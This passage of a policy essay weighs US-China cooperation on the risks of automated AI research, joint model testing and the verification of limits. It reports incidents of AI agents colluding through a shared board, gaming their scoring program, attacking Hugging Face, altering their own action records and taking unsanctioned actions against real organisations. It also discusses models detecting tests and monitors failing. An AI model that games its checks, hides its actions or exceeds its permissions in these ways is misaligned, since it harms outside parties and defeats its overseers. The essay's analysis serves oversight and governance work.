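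Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese researchers tend to expect general AI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, whereas Americans imagine a fast loop of software improving software. These expectations match each country's strengths, robotics in China and chips in the United States. A loop that runs through factories would probably leave more time to notice faults. But Qian warns that each side may fail to recognise what the other is building. Thorbecke cites her argument that many Westerners underestimate China's progress in self-improvement, partly because Chinese researchers use different terms for it.

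The two readings can both be right, because one is mainly about the government and the other about the labs. The evidence best fits a state that wants AI in every industry and labs that pursue general, self-improving AI as far as their chips allow. That is less reassuring than the first reading alone, since a lab could lose control of a system without Beijing deciding to race. It also leaves some room for restraint, because a government that has not staked its future on superintelligence gives up less by limiting it. If Beijing directed scarce chips to one or two labs for self-improvement research, the first reading would be hard to defend. A binding rule like Fang's, enforced on models used inside the labs, would be strong evidence for it.

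## The case for containing the risk together, and the case against

Officials and scientists in both countries worry about losing control of AI, but a shared worry is not enough reason to make an arrangement with a rival. The argument for engagement runs roughly as follows:

1. Automated AI research could make AI improve faster than people can oversee it.
2. If a developer lost control of a powerful system, the harm would spread to other countries, including the rival.
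3. Neither country will slow down for long on its own.
4. Each country would therefore gain from some arrangement with the other.

The fourth statement doesn't quite follow from the first three, because it also assumes that some arrangement would reduce the danger enough to outweigh its drawbacks, even if the other side behaves badly.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most vivid evidence for the first premise comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on a set of hacking tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days at the company in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Each agent had its own sandbox, but on 8 July one that could not find an honest way to solve its task set up a message board that the others could reach.

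About 1,200 agents used the board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). Their written reasoning shows that the most common motive was to learn how the scoring program worked so they could trick it. Some agents ended their own runs to gather information for the rest. Others tried to alter the records of their actions, though the investigators saw no successful change to the main transcripts.

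Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself. It had already told law enforcement when OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests days later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, shut down the unreleased model behind most of the activity and paused some of its training. State attorneys general opened investigations, and California sued the company in November.

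Other labs have had milder incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. In a British government test, the testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. It took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

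None of these agents was doing AI research, and the economic damage was small. Greenblatt adds that OpenAI's agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The investigators had no mandate to examine OpenAI's safeguards. METR wants independent researchers to trace such behaviour to the training that produced it, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

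The incident is still highly relevant to automated research. OpenAI lost track of more than a thousand of its own agents for days, and a lab that automated its research would run many more. The agents also targeted the program that scored them. A lab automating its research would use a program like that to decide which changes to a model to keep, so agents that learned to fool it could pass off a worse or less obedient model as an improvement. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

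### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the dangers from its own models. It raised one rating, for harm by misaligned models in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists some reasons for doubt, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes and that their behaviour might change suddenly with scale.

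Three METR researchers reviewed that part of the report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low in July, but thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

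The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. The review's main finding supports the first premise better than the Hugging Face attack does. If models are safe mostly because they are weak, they will become less safe as they get stronger, and automated research is meant to make them stronger quickly. The review shows only that one of the more open labs could not demonstrate that oversight would work, not that oversight will fail.

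### Would the harm cross borders?

OpenAI's agents reached other companies over the internet, and they could have reached companies abroad in the same way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, but even a much smaller botnet would cross borders.

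Other failures might affect only the country where they happen. An agent that quietly sabotaged its developer's research would mostly hurt that developer, at least until the developer released a model affected by the sabotage. The second premise is therefore stronger for hacking and biological weapons than for loss of control in general.

China has its own reasons to care about American accidents. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests that the Communist Party probably worries more about an American lab rushing out a model than about Chinese labs, which it thinks it has under control. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Party's hold on power. This is a guess about Beijing's thinking, but it fits with how quickly Chinese regulators added something very like the Hugging Face attack to their safety framework.

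### Why neither side slows down alone

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has claimed that the United States can't pause, because China won't. Taken literally, this rules out only an American pause that China doesn't join, so it supports the third premise, though people often treat it as an argument against engagement. A Chinese official could say the same about the Americans.

Bessent may also have meant that no Chinese promise would be good enough. The Center for American Progress acknowledges both readings. Chinese cooperation could change the American position only if the first reading is right. Washington would have to make an offer to find out what Beijing would accept.

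The premise needs the words "for long" because OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training after their July disclosures. They had largely restarted by September, once they had strengthened their safeguards. Companies will evidently stop to repair a particular fault, but they are much less willing to give up months of progress while their rivals carry on.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

People inside the companies made the same argument on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", says that AI could make the future dramatically better but that this is not guaranteed. The leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". Nobody can easily predict how much that would speed up progress, but the signatories see a real risk that capabilities will advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems.

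Industry, government and society therefore "may need the option to buy time" to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. But every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. The signatories ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, building on existing work to monitor new models.

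They are asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". The text doesn't mention China, although a pacing effort that left China out would do little about US-China competition.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on launch day, when it had 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter of them anonymous. Willison gives a later total of 1,324. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, also signed.

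On the evening of 28 July, the letter had 546 signatories from Anthropic (9.8% of staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google and DeepMind (1.9%), according to a count reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the newsletter writer thezvi. The percentages are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn. Most employees did not sign, but the senior researchers who did are among the people best placed to know how far automation has gone.

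OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios. Anthropic pointed to its own 4 June report on self-improvement, which CFR's *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* considers the company's most important news of that month. Meta was divided, with its chief scientist signing the letter on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg said rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

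Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter "softpedaling" and would have asked for the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. thezvi thinks the letter was deliberately vague and that many people would not have signed if it had included the word "stop". Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said the labs "could just stop". Other critics suspected the big companies of trying to shut out smaller competitors. That suspicion is reasonable because OpenAI helped draft the letter, but the letter proposes no rule that would exclude anyone.

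In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the labs to agree immediately on a pacing framework. Later that month, Amodei called for an immediate slowdown, in which companies would continue training but take enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm this. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

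Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and Anthropic has promised to do this regardless of what its rivals decide. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wants American law to set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement.

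### What the two governments could do

American analysts have proposed quite different arrangements with Beijing. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose their own and summarise several others in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary.

| Who | What the two sides would do | Would one side's steps depend on the other's? |
|---|---|---|
| Center for American Progress | Open a hotline, define the threat, set up a working group, publish safety research, issue a joint statement | For the joint steps, yes; either could publish research alone |
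| MacCarthy and Schonander | Hold regular expert exchanges on testing and reducing risks | No |
| Matt Sheehan | Take "parallel" actions and discuss them | No |
| Christina Knight and Scott Singer | Build a shared understanding of risk and share best practices | Not necessarily |
| Chris McGuire | Accept some limits on Chinese AI and modest ones on American AI, while the US tightens chip controls | Yes |

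The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, wrote its list of proposals for the talks the two governments had planned for September. It wanted the Americans to begin with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack and take Chinese questions. The two sides would then define "genuine security threat", narrowly at first. The phrase comes from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which wanted the talks to separate such threats from technological competition. The working group would study how each country uses tests and restrictions to pace AI development, and Trump and Xi would issue a statement on loss of control of AI.

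MacCarthy and Schonander want a more modest arrangement, in which experts from both governments would compare how they test for and reduce dangers such as hacking, weapons and unreliable software. The two sides would not trade concessions or negotiate over export controls, limits on open models or Chinese access to American models. Their precedent is from 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi each affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, without either leader's restraint depending on the other's.

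Sheehan's idea of parallel action is similar, and Knight and Singer's shared methods would fit within it. These proposals work well for precautions that each country would take anyway once it understood the danger. They can't solve the problem in the third premise, where each side would slow down only if the other did, because they are designed to keep each side's actions independent of the other's.

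McGuire, a former Biden administration official, includes mutual limits in his proposal. But he also wants Washington to tighten chip controls to keep the largest possible lead, and he would leave those controls out of the talks. Beijing would be accepting limits on its AI while the United States worked to hold China back. It might still agree if it feared an American accident enough to value even modest American restraint, but the offer would be hard to sell in China.

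Sharing evidence first makes sense even if the goal is binding limits, because governments that disagree about the danger may both race. If a briefing on the July attack left a Chinese official more worried about Chinese AI agents, that official would have a reason to act even without a treaty.

### Would China cheat, or use the talks to catch up?

A limit on AI research would be easy to break in secret, because forbidden work would look much like permitted work from outside the data centre. If the United States kept the agreement and China did not, the United States would lose its lead. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) tells American officials to doubt that guardrails they can't verify or enforce will constrain China. He also sees growing evidence that Beijing is not keeping commitments from the May summit, such as buying American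 farm products. If Beijing is slow to buy soybeans when purchases are easy to count, it may be even slower to honour a limit on experiments that outsiders can't see. Chinese labs could also learn from safety meetings how American labs build their models.

This is a good reason to refuse a limit that nobody can check, but a much weaker reason to refuse a hotline or an exchange of testing methods. If China ignored the hotline, the United States would have lost very little. The Center for American Progress argues that publishing research on alignment and control could be worthwhile even if China published nothing, because it might make Chinese models safer.

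The think tank also claims, less convincingly, that such research gives nobody a lasting competitive advantage. A method that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so American labs would help their rivals somewhat by publishing it. They would have to judge case by case whether the added safety was worth it.

### Does a lead make concessions unnecessary?

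In a May policy paper, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and already have a substantial lead in compute, so their main task is not to waste it. On this view, the United States should keep China short of chips and use the extra time to work on safety. An agreement would add little to what the lead already provides, and could slow down the only country able to set the rules.

Brundage and Werner (2025) reply in *America First Meets Safety First* that export controls can only delay very powerful AI in China. China has plenty of skilled engineers, Washington can't keep it short of compute forever, and each tenfold increase in compute brings a much smaller gain in performance. Even a permanent American lead would leave a dangerous Chinese system in the world. Harding, who opposes selling China more advanced chips, quotes analysts who think its AI industry may overcome its compute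 shortage in 24 to 36 months.

Brundage and Werner wrote before the recent evidence that automated research is speeding up. If automated research lets the leader pull away, the lead could last longer than they expected. A longer lead would protect Americans from falling behind, but it wouldn't protect them from an accident in a Chinese lab rushing to catch up.

ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's position to religious dogma, meaning confidence without a basis in fact. That seems too harsh now that Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety. But he still supports chip controls, and Beijing may find it hard to separate the two policies.

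### Would talks lend Beijing legitimacy?

A joint statement by Trump and Xi would make the Chinese government look like a responsible guardian of AI, although China is the largest exporter of surveillance equipment. Beijing could then say that new chip controls breached the spirit of cooperation. Harding warns that a stable relationship would serve Beijing if it restrained American responses while Chinese pressure continued. He wants Washington to judge summits by what China does afterwards, not by symbolic announcements, and the think tank's proposed presidential statement is largely symbolic.

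Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) discussed loss of control with researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing in April. In *Ahead of Beijing*, they argue that common cause on this risk "is not a concession", and that if Americans stay away, others will build the frameworks without them. The Cold War also gives some support to talking, since the United States signed arms control agreements and set up hotlines with the Soviet Union while the two competed all over the world.

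The objection bears more on the form of the talks than on whether they should happen. Regular meetings between technical experts give Beijing little to celebrate. A summit declaration gives it more, so in return Washington should want something more concrete than a statement of concern.

### Is self-improving AI too speculative to negotiate about?

No lab has shown that AI can run the whole research process without people. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread detailed instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about what to measure. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's study, so Chinese officials would also have to accept some of the evidence for the danger without being able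 to check it. A government could reasonably refuse to give up a real advantage for protection against something that may never happen.

The METR testers also said their tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. Waiting for proof is risky if governments would need years to build the tools for a slowdown and labs might need only months to fully automate AI research.

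Uncertainty is a good reason to hold off on an expensive limit today, but not to put off preparing. The two governments could agree on a limit that applies only after a model passes a defined test of research ability. If no model ever passes, they will have paid only for the testing. A hotline would be useful even then, because agents can cause incidents without any self-improvement, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face.

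### Should rules at home come first?

The incidents that alarmed people in July involved American models, and Washington can regulate American companies without China's agreement. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself, pointing out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was ahead in the race and preparing to go public. A leading lab has an obvious interest in rules that its own executives help write. Diplomacy could also give Congress an excuse to put off difficult rules until China agreed to match them.

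Engagement doesn't have to delay domestic law. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Gottheimer (2026) both backs the letter and calls for mandatory American rules. Such rules would also help in the talks, because CCTV's second condition was that the United States must first show that any rules bind its own companies. CCTV named Anthropic as a company to investigate.

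The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has already met most of that condition. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models for several weeks in June, while the government's voluntary testing framework exempts Chinese open-weight models. But the framework is secret, so the Chinese government can't check what it requires.

This objection is right about the order of some steps. Audits, incident reports and disclosure of how labs use their internal models would reduce the American lead only slightly, and Washington could require them now. A binding speed limit would reduce it more, so Bessent's worry about China applies again. Even the smaller steps are coming slowly. Illinois, for example, will not require independent audits of frontier models until January 2028.

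## What joint assessment would involve

A limit that takes effect only when a model passes a test of research ability would require a test that both governments accept, and they do not have one. They could develop it through joint assessment, in which American and Chinese bodies would test models for the same dangers and compare their methods or results.

China has shown some interest in joint assessment. According to the Center for American Progress, a post from the state broadcaster CCTV in late August called for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm. The phrase could mean anything from agreeing on definitions to letting a rival's engineers examine an unreleased model.

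### From shared definitions to each other's models

| Form of assessment | What each side hands over | What each side learns | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | What it means by terms such as "loss of control" | Whether both fear the same thing | Almost nothing |
| Exchanged test methods | Its rules for running and scoring tests | How good the other's testing is | Tricks for getting more out of a model |
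| Parallel tests on agreed tasks | The tasks, or a detailed description of them | Whether both set-ups give the same answer | Tasks that a lab could train on |
| Exchanged results | Scores, or just "passed" and "failed" | Roughly how dangerous the other's models are | Progress on unreleased models |
| Testing each other's models | Access to a model | How the model behaves, without taking its owner's word | The model's abilities and the tester's private tasks |

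Unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts have already produced three reports on AI terminology, according to CISS, the Tsinghua security centre. IFP wants the two governments to go further and write matching guidelines for managing the risks of automated research. It points out that companies from both countries signed a set of safety commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

Something like an unplanned parallel test has also happened. Shanghai AI Lab built its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's. Since the two teams had not agreed on tasks beforehand, the similarity is encouraging but hard to interpret.

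Exchanging results is riskier, because news of a rival's progress can make a race worse. One precaution is to report only whether a model has reached a threshold. FutureSearch (2026) notes that Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists its two thresholds for automated research as "not reached". That entry reveals almost nothing about Google's methods, but a change to "reached" would still give every competitor important information about Google's progress.

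Testing each other's models would require much more of the United States than of China. Anyone can already test Chinese open-weight models on their own computers, and UK AISI planned to do this with Kimi K3 as soon as Moonshot published the weights. Chinese testers cannot do the same with Claude or GPT. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep access to American models out of the talks, so any agreement is likely to be limited to exchanging results.

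### A test can double as training material

The main difficulty is that a test for a dangerous ability can also be used to develop it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of a hacking test, which a developer could also use to train a model to hack. This takes little extra work because a good test consists of realistic tasks and a program that scores each attempt, and reinforcement learning needs both.

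The problem is worse for automated research than for hacking. A test of research ability is a collection of research tasks with automatic scoring, which is what a lab needs to train better research agents. Z.ai used its own agents to build environments like these. If CAISI sent China a thorough test, the test might save a Chinese lab months of work.

Tests of behaviour fail in a different way. If the two sides exchanged a test of whether a model deceives its supervisors, a lab could train its model until it passed, and the model might learn to recognise the test and keep deceiving people in other situations.

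The two sides could share their testing methods without revealing what the tests found. For hacking tests, they could exchange the number of attempts a model gets, its token limit, the tools it can use and the milestones that earn credit. They would withhold the software flaws, the working exploits and the prompts that produced them. Each side would then build its own tasks and keep them secret.

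Methods cannot be fully separated from findings, though. Testing well depends largely on getting a model to do its best, and a technique that raises a test score usually makes the model more useful too. RAND would prefer the two countries to avoid technical cooperation and discuss risk management, incident reporting and "red lines" (the points at which an ability or behaviour becomes alarming). It warns that interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs.

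A common reply is that Chinese researchers will discover most of this anyway. RAND agrees that this is partly true but thinks a delay of a few months could still matter, especially if progress speeds up. That is a reasonable concern about techniques for improving models, but a much weaker reason not to share a token limit or a scoring rule.

### What happened with nuclear locks

During the Cold War, the United States shared permissive action link technology with the Soviet Union because a rogue or accidental Soviet launch would have killed Americans. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed without the right code. RAND uses the case to argue that a country may, out of self-interest, want its competitors to be safer.

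The United States did not manage the same thing with China or Pakistan, although circumstances tended to favour sharing. RAND attributes the difference to the years American and Soviet specialists had spent dealing with each other, a history the United States lacked with the other two countries. American officials also worried that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness, which could have raised the overall risk.

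Three cases are thin evidence, and the Soviet Union differed from China and Pakistan in many ways besides its contacts with American experts. Still, following the lesson RAND draws takes few resources. If specialists need years to get to know each other, they should start before anyone needs them to agree on something difficult.

The concern raised by Pakistan's case is greater for AI, because a method that makes an AI agent more reliable also makes people more willing to give it important work, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. RAND gives the example of military systems, where a somewhat safer but still unreliable AI could start a crisis.

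Before using a rival's safety tool, a government must also trust that it contains no backdoor. According to CISS, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally. A Chinese lab is therefore unlikely to install American monitoring software on its research computers. It might build its own version from a written description, which is another reason to exchange methods before tools.

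### Measuring how much of the research AI does

Governments also need to know how far a lab has automated its research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measurements and recommends using them together, because each has serious weaknesses on its own. The table covers the kinds of measurement most useful for a joint assessment.

| Measurement | How a lab would produce it | What a rival might learn | A form that gives away little |
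|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research work done by AI | Staff rate each kind of task on a common scale | How much it trusts its agents | Percentage at each level |
| Speed-up over human teams | People, people with AI, and AI alone do similar tasks | How good its internal models are | One ratio, with the tasks kept private |
| Compute for AI-run experiments | The lab sorts its computer logs by activity | Which research it is betting on | Total for several companies |
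| Incidents | The lab counts attempts to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Weak points in its security | Counts by severity |

A common scale already exists for measuring the share of research work that AI does. Epoch AI has divided a frontier lab's research into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic used this scale to report that Claude "led" 26% of its research and development in August 2026. "Led" means that the model does most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the output. A Chinese lab could publish its own percentage without revealing any of its methods, though a company's staff can easily skew their ratings up or down.

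The speed-up is harder to fake and more expensive to measure. Suppose a set of tasks takes people 40 hours, people with AI 16 hours and AI alone 10 hours, with equally good results. AI has made the team two and a half times as fast, and human involvement now slows the work down. Chan and colleagues caution that the result depends on how skilled the people are and which tasks the testers choose. Ratios from a Beijing lab and a San Francisco lab would be comparable only if both labs used similar people and tasks.

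Compute is the most sensitive of these. How a lab divides its compute among pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments shows competitors where it expects the next gains. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting this to governments confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. They recommend the same for compute's share of research spending, the use of AI in major decisions, and incidents. IFP proposes that companies voluntarily publish much of this information, including how they divide their compute. It thinks leading labs in both countries already understand most of the general science, so publishing would barely change the balance between them. It makes an exception for new breakthroughs.

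IFP is probably right about general science, but a company's compute split is different, and an industry total seems better to exchange with a rival. Beijing would see only the total. The drawback is that if only three American labs contribute, each can subtract its own figure to find the combined figure for the other two.

Incident counts can mislead badly, because a lab that watches its agents closely will report more incidents than one that doesn't. Chan and colleagues propose another measurement that would help. A lab instructs an AI system to sabotage research in a controlled setting and records how often its monitoring notices. If one lab reports 20 incidents and catches 90% of planted sabotage, the real number may be about 22. A lab that reports 10 and catches 25% may have had about 40. (Real sabotage could be easier or harder to catch than the planted kind, so these are rough corrections.)

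The United States might learn from China about incident reporting. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations required some form of it. IFP finds that neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have made OpenAI disclose the July break-in.

None of these figures shows when automation has gone too far. Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its published figures would trigger limits. They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research and question the staff responsible, who would have to explain it without AI help. If nobody understood an important part, work on it would stop until somebody did.

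The audit proposal is meant for individual labs and does not discuss China. But a pass rate from such audits would reveal little about a lab's research, and it would address the gap between a human approving a new model and a human understanding it. The difficulty would be finding auditors both governments trusted.

### What existing tests and exchanges offer

The test of Kimi K3's hacking ability by the UK's AISI and the US's CAISI is the closest thing to a ready-made procedure for joint assessment. They used the same tasks, capped each attempt on a simulated network at 100 million tokens, and published a single account of the results, with error bars. They found Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models.

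The two institutes also had advantages that a US-China partnership would lack. They are allies examining a third country's model, and the American companies presumably helped them switch off safeguards. Even so, Moonshot's hosting set-up limited what they could test. More generally, a tester who sends private tasks to a rival's servers may be giving the rival a copy of them.

A wider group of government institutes has been comparing methods since 2024, originally as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1-405B and found that small differences in method affected the results. An open model was a sensible choice because nobody needed the developer's permission to test it. The network met in Seoul this July to continue work on good testing practice, according to UK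 AISI. China is not a member, but IFP thinks the members should work with countries that have similar institutes, such as China, to align risk guidelines and techniques for verifying agreements.

Unofficial exchanges between China and the West have gone further than official ones. Diplomats call these unofficial meetings Track 2, or Track 1.5 if some officials attend. Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed in 2024 that no AI system should improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* finds that research ties have proved resilient while cooperation on policy has collapsed.

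These meetings can prepare for a joint test but cannot order one. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) want more scientists and engineers to attend and American national laboratories to help organise the talks. They work at one of those laboratories, Sandia, and so may have an interest in the proposal, but it is sound because Sandia's staff have experience of technical work on arms control. CISS also supports joint discussion of evaluation and safety testing, a more modest aim than joint testing.

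### One exercise from start to finish

The US and Chinese governments could jointly assess how often AI research agents cheat. The Hugging Face attack makes the question relevant to both, and the answer would not help anyone build a weapon.

The two sides would first agree on what counts as cheating. In the test, an agent gets a small research job, such as training a tiny model as well as it can in eight hours, and the testers leave a flaw in the program that scores its work. The agent cheats if it alters the program or its own records. The sides could still disagree about which part of this matters, since a Chinese official might care mainly that the agent exceeded its permissions and an American that it hid the fact. Counting breaches of permission and concealment separately would solve this.

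Each institute then writes its own tasks to a common description. It keeps most of them secret so that labs cannot train on them, and swaps a few as samples. One side could leave flaws in its tasks that are harder to find, which would make its models look more honest.

To check for this, each institute runs the same open-weight model 200 times with the same tools and token limit. If one finds cheating in 12% of runs and the other in 15%, chance could easily explain the difference. If the other finds it in 30%, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the institutes have to find out how their tasks or set-ups differ before they go on.

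Next, each side tests its own country's best models. This step is the most likely to fail. The models that matter most for automated research are the ones labs use internally, and a company may refuse to provide its best one or offer an older version. Even with the right model, a low score could be misleading. Chan and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour. Also, if an agent never cheats in 200 runs, its true cheating rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 1,500 cases in every 100,000 jobs.

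The testing itself carries some danger. During one of UK AISI's hacking tests, agents acted against real people and organisations. If that happened in a joint exercise and the target was in the other country, the testers would need to explain it very quickly.

The institutes then exchange results at an agreed hour, so that neither can adjust its figures after seeing the other's. They might report cheating rates in broad bands, such as below 1%, 1% to 10% and above 10%, and publish the method with them. With 200 runs, neither could justify reporting the lowest band, because ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 runs with no cheating.

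It is unclear whether anyone could act on a bad result. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' support produces only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response. CAISI can run the tests, but IFP thinks it needs 184 staff, a budget of at least $84 million a year and direct access to senior officials.

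Even if both countries reported a good result, such as cheating below 1%, sceptics in Washington and Beijing would ask whether the other side had tested its best model, and the institutes would have no way to prove that they had.

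## How a limit on automated research could be checked

A limit on automated research would be hard to check because each government would have to show that its labs were not breaking it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists proving a negative among the main difficulties of verification, along with the risk that inspections expose secrets. How hard verification is depends on what the two governments agree to limit.

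### What a limit could apply to

| Limit | What inspectors would check | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | How many operations a run used | Better algorithms |
| Compute for AI-run research | What work the chips were doing | Passing research off as customer work |
| Release of models | Whether the lab tested the model first | Using the model only inside the lab |
| Pace of capability | Test scores at fixed intervals | Holding back the best model |

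Most proposals start with training runs. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that frontier training needs huge amounts of compute, which is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a limit on release that would require labs to test powerful models for risks to international security before deploying them widely. Such a limit would do little about models that labs use only internally.

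Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how far capabilities may rise within a set period. This limit addresses the underlying worry most directly, but it relies on test scores, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. IFP would set danger thresholds for particular research activities. If a lab crossed one, the government would push it to move chips and staff to serving customers or to safety work. This proposal is the closest to a limit on automated research itself, and probably the hardest to check.

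### Why automated research is hard to see

A frontier training run uses thousands of chips for months, but much research needs far less computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had needed fewer than eight H100s for about half of these methods, and eight H100s fit in a single server.

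Research agents are also hard to tell apart from other agents. An agent designing an experiment generates tokens on the same chips and in the same way as an agent repairing a customer's website. A person or a program would have to read the prompts and outputs to distinguish them, but a lab could disguise forbidden research as permitted work.

Automating research also removes potential witnesses. Scher estimates that frontier research depends on thousands or tens of thousands of people, few enough to interview. Once AI can do the research, a secret project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Monitoring does get easier in one way, because constant surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than that of people.

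A lab that broke the limit would still need a big cluster to test whether its discoveries work at larger scale, and a long training run to use them in a frontier model. Scher therefore wants inspectors to check the code of large training runs for unfamiliar methods. These inspections would not catch a government that has a large secret data centre, a problem Scher considers the most difficult.

### Six layers of verification

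Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and propose six largely independent ways to check an agreement.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of what it ran | Some features exist, but hard problems remain | Neither side may trust the other's chips |
| Network taps | A device compares traffic between chips with the declared work | Needs development; some versions fit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
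| Analog sensors | Power meters show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs development; fits existing chips | Needs computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through protected channels | Nearly ready | Depends on how loyal the cheats' colleagues are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Nearly ready | Some people lie well |
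| National intelligence | Each country spies on the other | Already in use | Hard to show the evidence to anyone else |

In the sensor layer, a lab would declare every job its data centre ran. Inspectors would pick some at random and rerun parts of them on trusted computers to see whether the results match. If 2% of the declared jobs were false, checking 100 of them at random this way would expose at least one false job about 87% of the time. The declared jobs would also have to add up to the site's total computing, which inspectors would estimate from power readings.

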